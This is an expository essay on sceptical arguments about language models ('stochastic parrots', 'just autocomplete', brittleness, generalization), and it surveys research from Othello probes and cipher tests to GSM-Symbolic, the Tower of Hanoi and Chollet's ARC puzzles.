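In a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell called a language model a "stochastic parrot", the best-known phrase from this debate. "Stochastic" means involving chance. They meant that a language model stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. In the passage that Salvaggio examines sentence by sentence, they add that its text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind.

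Salvaggio largely accepts this but has the most trouble with the last item, because companies use human ratings to fit a chatbot's text to an imagined reader. He also notes that the passage is about what the text rests on, not every part of the system that produces it. Others have used the phrase far more loosely, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* counts at least seven distinct claims that people use it to make.

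Bender returned to the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2026, in a post of her own and in an *IEEE Spectrum* interview that her website dates to 30 June. She holds that the phrase describes what language models are and is not an empirical hypothesis about them. If so, a new model cannot disprove it by passing an exam or proving a theorem, and the phrase alone gives no reason to expect the model to fail. To predict failure, a forecaster would need a further premise connecting the description to a task, such as the one about arithmetic in the 2020 appendix, which was wrong.

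Bender does supply such a premise for translation. In "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", "they" most likely means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it most likely means the protestors. A translator into French has to know which, because the pronoun's gender may depend on it. Bender writes that a system can approximate the right choice from patterns in text, but that in the general case the task requires understanding the meaning and social knowledge. This is close to Bar-Hillel's argument about the pen. He named a sentence, so anyone can check his claim by having a machine translate it. Checking Bender's claim would require specifying which new sentences belong to the general case and how many errors a system may make on them.

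## "Just autocomplete": reasoning from the training objective

People who call chatbots "autocomplete" are usually arguing from how developers train them. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting what comes next in existing text, so they conclude that the model can only write what usually comes next. On this view, it should write fluently but fail wherever familiar phrasing doesn't lead to the right answer, as in arithmetic.

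### What the loss rewards

As described earlier, a model in next-token training pays a penalty of −ln p when it gave the correct token a probability of p. The average penalty over N tokens is called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose the text contains "17 × 24 = 408", and "408" is a single token. A model that gives "408" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If it gives "408" a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.11. A model that could predict only that some number comes next, and spread its probability evenly over a thousand numbers, would have a loss of 6.9. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token, so training favours any computation that raises that probability, including multiplication.

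A model could also get a low loss on products of two-digit numbers by memorising a table, since there are only 8,100 pairs and many of the products are on the web. But there are about 8 × 10²³ pairs of twelve-digit numbers, so a model can get a low loss on those only with a method that works for numbers it has never seen.

None of this shows that training will find such a method. In training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this can let a model fit the data by "cheating". In their test, several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write out the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to look ahead to see which path ends at the goal. Once the training text has supplied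 that step, the model only has to follow the path. It learns to follow paths but gets little training in choosing one, so it fails when it has to write the whole route itself. Transformers and Mamba, another kind of network, both failed in this way, although the task is easy to learn in principle.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure on parity, the task of determining whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. When the strings had 50 digits and few training examples showed the intermediate steps, transformers trained only on next-token prediction could not solve new strings, but adding reinforcement learning helped.

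A low average loss can also hide failures on rare, hard cases. If one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication problem, raising the model's probability for all those answers from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by only about 0.000002 nats. Finding out whether the model can multiply therefore requires testing it on multiplication problems.

### When a description implies a limit

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system cannot do something just because it can be described in deflating terms. They compare this to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings. They accept that such an argument can be valid, but only with evidence that a system fitting the description cannot do the thing in question.

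The piano also has limits that do follow from its hammers. A pianist, unlike a violinist, cannot make a held note grow louder, because the hammer has already left the string and the sound can only fade. This inference works because it applies to every instrument whose strings sound only when a hammer hits them. Harmony needs several notes at once, and hammers don't prevent that.

"It predicts the next token" rules out very little in this way. By the rules of probability, the chance of any whole text is the product of the chances of its tokens, each given the ones before:

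p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Someone who knew the right probabilities could perfectly imitate any source of text, including a mathematician at a keyboard, by picking one token at a time. Any limit on what a language model can write has to come from something else, such as how the network computes the probabilities or what it learned in training.

Millière and Buckner suggest testing the most dismissive account of a language model as a hypothesis. In their version, the model is a "Blockhead", a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which answers every question by looking up a reply people prepared in advance. Behaviour alone may not distinguish a Blockhead from a system that works out its answers, so they want researchers to examine the model's internal workings.

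### What researchers found inside

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data listed only the squares played, such as "E3", with no board, colours or rules, and the model learned to predict the next square.

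On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

The team then trained "probes", small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best had an error rate of 1.7%, while probes of an untrained network were wrong about a quarter of the time. A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the internal activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. If the network used this information, its predictions should switch to the moves that were legal on the edited board. They did, with an average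 of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the board more simply than this, by whether each disc belongs to the player about to move instead of whether it is black or white. A much simpler probe could read the board in these terms with up to 99.6% accuracy, and they could flip a disc in the representation by adding a single vector. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

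So next-token training can produce an internal model of what the text describes, at least when that is a small board with a few fixed rules. But the network doesn't seem to update the board as a person would. Nanda and colleagues found that, from the middle of the game onwards, it often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a shortcut may be enough. According to a later analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, the network appears to work out the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. It may also have learned a general method.

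Sceptics can fairly cite this, since a bundle of local rules may fail in positions that the rules don't cover, but this bundle makes only about one illegal prediction in 10,000. One commenter on the analysis thinks the bundle may be close to the best that the design allows. The network has eight layers, and replaying a game of up to 60 moves one at a time would take about as many layers as moves.

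*Anticipation in LLMs* describes how a model might rhyme without looking ahead to the rhyming word. After a line ending in "true", words that often come before "you" become slightly more likely, and each of them, once written, makes "you" more likely.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second in "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green". The method captures only part of what a model computes, and planning a line is much easier than planning a novel, but the model was clearly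 doing more than picking each word to fit the last few and finding a rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

This is less surprising given how training works. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that a transformer's later positions can use what it computed at earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts the computation at each position partly to help predict later tokens, and can do so even when this makes the next-token prediction somewhat less accurate.

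### Embers of autoregression

The training objective does support some good forecasts. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. ("Autoregression" means predicting each item in a sequence from the earlier ones.)

One of their tasks is decoding a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output is the one that maximises

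P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a decoded sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the sentence is. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second makes no difference. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero. If a network estimates that the right sentence fits the message 50 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times more common, it will favour the wrong one by 20 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it does.

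They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with less likely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They also compared common tasks with rare ones that are no harder. Shifting letters by 13 places, for instance, is over 100 times more common online than shifting them by 12. These are some of GPT-4's results:

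| Task | What varied | Accuracy when likely or common | Accuracy when unlikely or rare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoding a shift cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |

The mistakes tend to be fluent. When GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence in the rare 12-place cipher, about something not having been planned from the beginning, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could convert 328 degrees from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so spelling was not the problem. The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024),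 covers 11 tasks and five models and finds the same patterns.

McCoy and colleagues say they are predicting which cases will be harder for a language model, and don't claim that any are impossible for it. They could therefore use simple prompts, even though they knew that asking for step-by-step working would raise the scores.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) then tested o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they report that its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version, and a gap reappeared when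 the researchers made some of the tasks harder. They had expected mixed results because both next-word prediction and reinforcement learning had shaped the model.

Later cipher tests suggest the same effect, though they were not designed to vary the likelihood of the answer. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o's best score with a 12-place shift was 36% on natural text and 20% on random text. *CipherBank* (2025), whose tests included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, found that models made many errors in names, which are hard to guess from the surrounding words. These models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

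### What one pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, however long the input is. In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if the network's numbers have limited precision, a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of components, including ones that output the majority value of their inputs.

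Most complexity theorists believe that some simple-looking problems lie outside TC⁰, such as keeping track of five cups while somebody repeatedly rearranges them. If they are right, for any given transformer there is some number of rearrangements after which it can't always give the correct position of every cup in a single pass. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theorem is no reason to expect a wrong answer to "17 × 24 =".

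The limit loosens once the model writes down intermediate steps. If it notes the order of the cups after each rearrangement, it has to work out only one rearrangement at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that with enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang et al., 2026) likewise shows that generating text token by token can increase what a transformer can express. The process that people mock as "autocomplete" is therefore part of what lets these systems solve long problems. These theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them, as the path-finding and parity experiments showed.

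Yann LeCun and others have argued, more pessimistically, that errors accumulate when a model generates text token by token. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. At that rate a program of 2,000 tokens would be free of errors about once in 500 million attempts, yet chatbots often write working programs of that length. The calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong and that no error can be repaired. In practice the error rate can be far lower than 1%, and a model can notice and correct its mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* adds that the argument concerns only how a model generates text, and so misses cases where training never produced a good predictor.

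### After post-training

The systems that people call autocomplete have also had further training. For her reply to Harper in The Argument, Kelsey Piper installed GPT-2, a base model without that training, and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued with an invented history of a president who resigned "under fire" and entered Congress in 1887. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a story about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. A current chatbot wrote a mediocre poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes. Piper also points out that a chatbot can write deliberately improbable sentences when asked, which would be odd if it could only produce the likeliest text.

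Piper is right that post-training changes the goal from matching existing text to earning rewards, for example for correct answers. Her claim that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from what developers do after next-token training is weaker. Her comparison with GPT-2 exaggerates the effect of post-training because GPT-2 is also tiny and dates from 2019, as she partly acknowledges. GPT-3 could do simple sums before any post-training.

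Lin treats "just next-token predictors" as the first of six misconceptions about language models, and traces them to four distinctions that people overlook:

- between the training objective and the finished system;
- between the range of texts a model could produce and the one it happens to produce;
- between what is stored in the weights, in the current conversation and in outside databases;
- between being able to do a task and being an agent with beliefs and goals.

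The autocomplete argument leaves out the first. Ignoring the second leads people to say that a model must produce "the average of the internet", although blandness often comes from settings that developers choose. Lin gives PaperQA2, which finds and reads scientific papers before answering, as an example of what the surrounding system can add. Its precision on questions about the literature was 85.2%, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

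A reader replied to Piper that language models "in all stages of production are next token predictors", and that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions. Lin agrees that every call to the model is still next-token prediction. This correctly describes how the model produces text, and Piper is wrong to call it false. But after post-training, a "likely" token is likely according to the adjusted weights and may be rare on the internet, so the description gives no reason to expect the typical internet answer.

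The same reader argued that almost all the information in a chatbot comes from the base model. McCoy and colleagues chose to study next-token training for much the same reason, since it is by far the longer phase, and the results for o1 suggest that its influence persists. McCoy and colleagues propose giving models a way to run code. A chatbot with that tool can write a short Python program, still one token at a time, to decode the cipher, and the program will work as well on a shuffled sentence about dogs and jungles as on an ordinary one.

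## Brittleness: tests meant to expose a lack of understanding

The cipher tests exposed a weakness in GPT-4 by changing something that should not have mattered. Sceptics have often used this method to argue more broadly that AI systems lack understanding. They reason that a system that only matches surface patterns will do well on familiar questions but badly once somebody rewords them, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant detail. Researchers call this failure brittleness. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes it as a key indicator that earlier AI systems lacked understanding.

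This is a fair test of functional understanding, which includes applying knowledge to new cases. But the result describes the system tested, and anyone using it to forecast what later systems can do needs a reason to expect the same fault in them.

### Shortcuts in BERT

Two of the sceptics' best results concern BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in missing words, and developers then train it further on examples of a particular task.

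*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a task in which a system reads a short argument and picks the assumption that makes its conclusion follow. One argument is that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The system must choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". BERT's best run scored 77%, while people without training averaged 80%.

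Niven and Kao were suspicious, because nobody had given BERT the background knowledge the task seems to need. They found that when only one of the two statements contained the word "not", that statement was correct 61% of the time. BERT still scored up to 71% when they removed the arguments and showed it only the statements. They then added a reversed copy of every item, in which Google *is* a harmful monopoly and the other statement is correct, so that words like "not" no longer indicated the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

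McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, predicted which shortcuts models would learn before testing for them. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another. In a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported the shortcut "say yes if all the words of the second sentence appear in the first", and only 261 contradicted it. The researchers then wrote sentence pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. BERT scored 84% on the standard test but 0% on new pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", because it always said that the first sentence implied the second. On a sample of the new test, three linguists averaged 97% and online workers 76%.

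This forecast of failure was correct, and it came from counting training examples. McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training set for not showing how the difference between subjects and objects mattered. Other experiments had shown that BERT could tell the two apart, so they did not conclude that it was incapable of the task.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to be free of such shortcuts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) tells its history. In the best-known item, the test-taker must say what is too large in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "large" becomes "small". Levesque named such pairs after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original version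 of Bender's sentence about protestors and a permit.

The designers rejected pairs that word association could solve, such as one containing "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" should be right only half the time. People score about 95%. The designers thought a program that reliably scored above 50% would have achieved something significant in understanding.

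Hofstadter disagreed. In a 2011 email to Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the sentences, he predicted that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow problem without making progress on language understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said a smart graduate student could probably solve it.

At the only competition, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that no program beat chance on the original sentences until 2018, when one scored 57.1%. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019 by training a language model further, and another team had reached 90.1% by November.

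The claim that a task requires understanding usually goes unstated, but Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers, had relied on it and explicitly withdrew it. They concluded that they had been wrong to think that working out what a pronoun refers to requires commonsense reasoning, and they warn against assuming that a machine must do a task the way people do.

They did not credit the programs with common sense. Other researchers had found that simple associations could solve 37 of 273 sentences after all, and that scores dropped considerably under stricter testing. Kocijan and colleagues suggested harder tests, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or doing a new task explained in words. Chatbots now routinely do both, though they make mistakes.

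### Questions that stumped GPT-3

In August 2020 Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus published an article in *MIT Technology Review* about GPT-3's failures. In one prompt, you pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued that you drink it and "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit is stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer decide to wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of the world its words describe. GPT-3's training partly explains these failures, because it was a base model that continued stories, and in stories people who sniff a suspicious drink often come to harm.

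Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, and Hofstadter published the results in *The Economist* in June 2022. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered that they typically eat toast and fruit. It also gave a date on which Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 seemed to have no idea that it had no idea.

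But two years earlier Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, had given GPT-3 a prompt in which an AI answers nonsense questions with "yo be real". GPT-3 then rejected many new nonsense questions and answered many sensible ones. It could partly tell the two kinds apart, but did so only when the prompt made clear that it could reject a question.

Today's chatbots answer that the juice is safe to drink and that fried eggs do not eat. They also usually get new questions of the same kind right, which matters more because the published questions have been on the web for years and may be in the chatbots' training data.

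Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year. In a podcast interview released in mid-2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he now expected AI to surpass people soon. He had long thought that a mind depends on loops, in which a system represents and acts on itself, and he could not see how a network that passes signals in only one direction could produce deep thinking. Such a network does run in a loop when it writes one token at a time. But he still complained that July, in *The Atlantic*, about GPT-4's hollow imitation of his own writing.

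In March 2023 Noam Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in *The New York Times*. They wrote that because such programs cannot explain the rules of syntax, they may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that he is too stubborn for others to talk to. They inferred this failure from their theory of language, and the essay included no test of the example. Readers who tried the sentence on ChatGPT reported that it gave the right meaning.

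They also argued that language models cannot distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small models on English and on artificial versions of it with features no human language has, such as scrambled word order. The models learned real English more easily. This counts against the claim, though it doesn't show that the models learn language as children do.

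### A bet about pictures

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, struggled to combine several objects in the right relations. He expected larger models to fix this. A reader called Vitor replied that the failure reflected the lack of "an actual internal world model", and that truly solving it might require human-level AI. They agreed on five prompts, including:

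- a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth;
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick.

On 1 June 2025 they would give each prompt to the best available model ten times. Alexander would win if at least three of the five prompts produced at least one picture that was right in every detail.

Vitor had evidence for his view. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (Moore 2022) cites several studies in which DALL-E 2 and similar models failed to combine words and images correctly. Moore doubted that anyone could afford better performance, though he did not rule it out in principle. He extrapolated that perfect scores on a set of English tasks would take 2.59 × 10²⁶ training operations and about $1 billion, which he thought infeasible. Companies have since spent far more than $1 billion on AI.

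Alexander claimed victory after only three months, using pictures from a Google model, but withdrew the claim after readers objected that some details were wrong. In July 2025 he announced that he had won with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Vitor's prediction about the pictures was wrong, but his premise could still be right, since GPT-4o may have gained something like a world model in the meantime, which he had expected to be harder. The five prompts had been public for three years, so a developer could have trained on them, but GPT-4o also drew new combinations far better than DALL-E 2 had.

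### Changed numbers and small kiwis

A single odd answer does not show how often a model fails. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) measured how often models fail at school arithmetic. They turned 100 questions from a popular test into templates, filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers, and gave the resulting questions to 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one question with such a remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

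These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The drops in scores when a problem's numbers are changed are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score barely fell, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under a different statistical test that other researchers prefer.

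The irrelevant remarks are much better evidence. Even seeing eight worked solutions to the same question with different numbers did not help most models ignore the remark. A pupil might also assume that a teacher who mentions small kiwis wants them left out. The study did not give the questions to people, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to machines. Whatever the cause, a system that subtracts every irrelevant number would be too unreliable for work such as accounting.

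Later results have undermined the broader conclusion. As Keller and Eisenmann note, language models performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Systems that can do this can still make mistakes when given a misleading remark.

### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

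Examiners assume that a student who can define a haiku can also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption fails for language models, because they may misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't fit it, and then acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

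"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given conditions, and just as often when asked to edit one. It also got roughly 28% of yes-or-no questions wrong when classifying examples (a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing).

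This is direct evidence of a gap in functional understanding, though a human comparison would strengthen it. Mancoridis and colleagues show mistakes that a person who understood the concept would rarely make, but they did not measure how often people who can define the sunk cost fallacy fail to spot it in a stranger's story.

They also asked models to judge examples the models had generated themselves. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others at using concepts, and it failed 52% of the editing tasks. Reasoning apparently made its answers more consistent but not more accurate.

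### The Tower of Hanoi

The biggest public argument about brittleness began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

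The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

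Alex Lawsen replied that the models ran out of room to list the moves, and that they did well when he asked for a short program that would print them. If a move takes about ten tokens, a list for 13 disks needs about 82,000, which is over the limit. But a list for eight disks needs only about 2,600, and the models already failed at that size, typically making their first mistake around move 50.

Small slips could explain part of the collapse. A single wrong move counted as failure, so a model that got each move wrong 0.5% of the time would solve five disks in 86% of attempts, eight in 28% and ten in 0.6%. A person writing out the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks by hand would probably slip too. But a constant error rate does not explain why Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks after getting past move 100 with ten.

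*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled with about eight or more disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

Later that year Elliot Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into single moves. They gave a small OpenAI model the strategy and the current position, and chose each move by a vote among repeated calls to the model. This system solved 20 disks, more than a million moves, without an error. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, the result does not show whether the model could find one. But it shows that a system can write out a long solution correctly even when it is built on a model that cannot reliably do so alone.

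Another of the Apple puzzles, River Crossing, had a clear mistake. Actors and their agents must cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a three-seat boat, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but the study counted these cases as failures. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini succeeded with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where this method doesn't work. The models in the Apple study had failed even with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

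### Fixing an example and fixing a weakness

When a new model answers an old trick question, its developers may have fixed the weakness, or the answer may have been in its training data. McCoy and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in 2019. They retrained BERT with 30,000 sentences like those it had failed on, and it then did very well on their test. When they left some sentence types out of the retraining, BERT handled some of the omitted types but scored 0% on one involving passive sentences. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, learning that a passive first sentence means the answer is "no". But it also improved on an unrelated set of comparisons, so it had learned something more general.

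Mirzadeh and colleagues got a worse result when they trained a small model on 10,000 arithmetic questions with one extra condition. The model improved slightly on those questions but got worse on questions with two extra conditions. Retraining KataGo against the ring attack similarly left it open to new versions of the attack.

The difference between GPT-4o and o1-preview is better evidence of a real improvement. OpenAI released o1-preview a month before *GSM-Symbolic* appeared, so the model cannot have been trained on the published variants. Two extra conditions lowered GPT-4o's score by about 7 points compared with the version that changed only names and numbers, but did not lower o1-preview's score. The irrelevant remarks still lowered o1-preview's score by about 15 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o.

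Identifying the specific weakness behind a failure also helps. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that the person would expect chocolate, but often said the same when the bag was transparent. This looked like an inability to keep track of beliefs. In 2025 other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text said that a person can see through a transparent bag. The models had often failed to work out what the person could see, which is a narrower fault than being unable to track beliefs and probably easier to fix.

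Within a few years, questions about juice, fried eggs and pronouns, both new and published, stopped being difficult for language models. Misleading remarks and long exact procedures still caused errors in the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, although less often or only on larger problems. The three controlled studies did not test any models from late 2026, so their failure rates should not be quoted as current. A forecaster who said in 2020 that GPT-3 would be unreliable on reworded questions was right. Extending that forecast to GPT-3's successors would have required evidence that more training could not remove the fault, which GPT-3's odd answers could not provide.

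## New problems and open-ended work: the prediction of poor generalization

A school arithmetic question with its numbers changed is still close to what a model saw in training. Many sceptics make the broader prediction that a system without understanding can recombine what it has seen but cannot handle anything new.

Nobody can test this prediction as it stands, because it does not say how new a problem has to be. Every proof recombines axioms and earlier theorems, and every English novel recombines 26 letters, so without some limit "recombining" also covers everything people do. At the other extreme, almost any two twelve-digit numbers are new to a model that has to multiply them, although the method is in textbooks. A sceptic who decides what was new only after seeing the result can always be right, by saying that any problem the system solved must have resembled something in its training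 data. To be testable, the prediction needs a measure of novelty that people can apply before they see the result.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed one in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with more programming or more training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without some of its weights, his formula averages this quantity over many tasks:

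skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. If two systems have the same priors and reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

Generalization difficulty measures how new the test is. Suppose you have the shortest program that fits the training cases and want the shortest one that handles the test cases. The generalization difficulty is the fraction of the second program that you would still have to write. If the second program is 1,000 bits long and the first saves you 600 bits, the difficulty is 0.4. If the first program already handles the test cases, the difficulty is zero, however unfamiliar they look. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task.

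As a practical substitute, Chollet designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some unstated change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the grids have green lines on a black background, and the change is to turn every area enclosed by green yellow. The first example also fits a narrower rule, that a black square turns yellow if it has green on all four sides. Later examples rule this out because they include enclosed areas several squares across, which turn entirely yellow. They also show that squares beside a line with a gap stay black. The solver then has to apply the rule to a much larger grid and get every square right.

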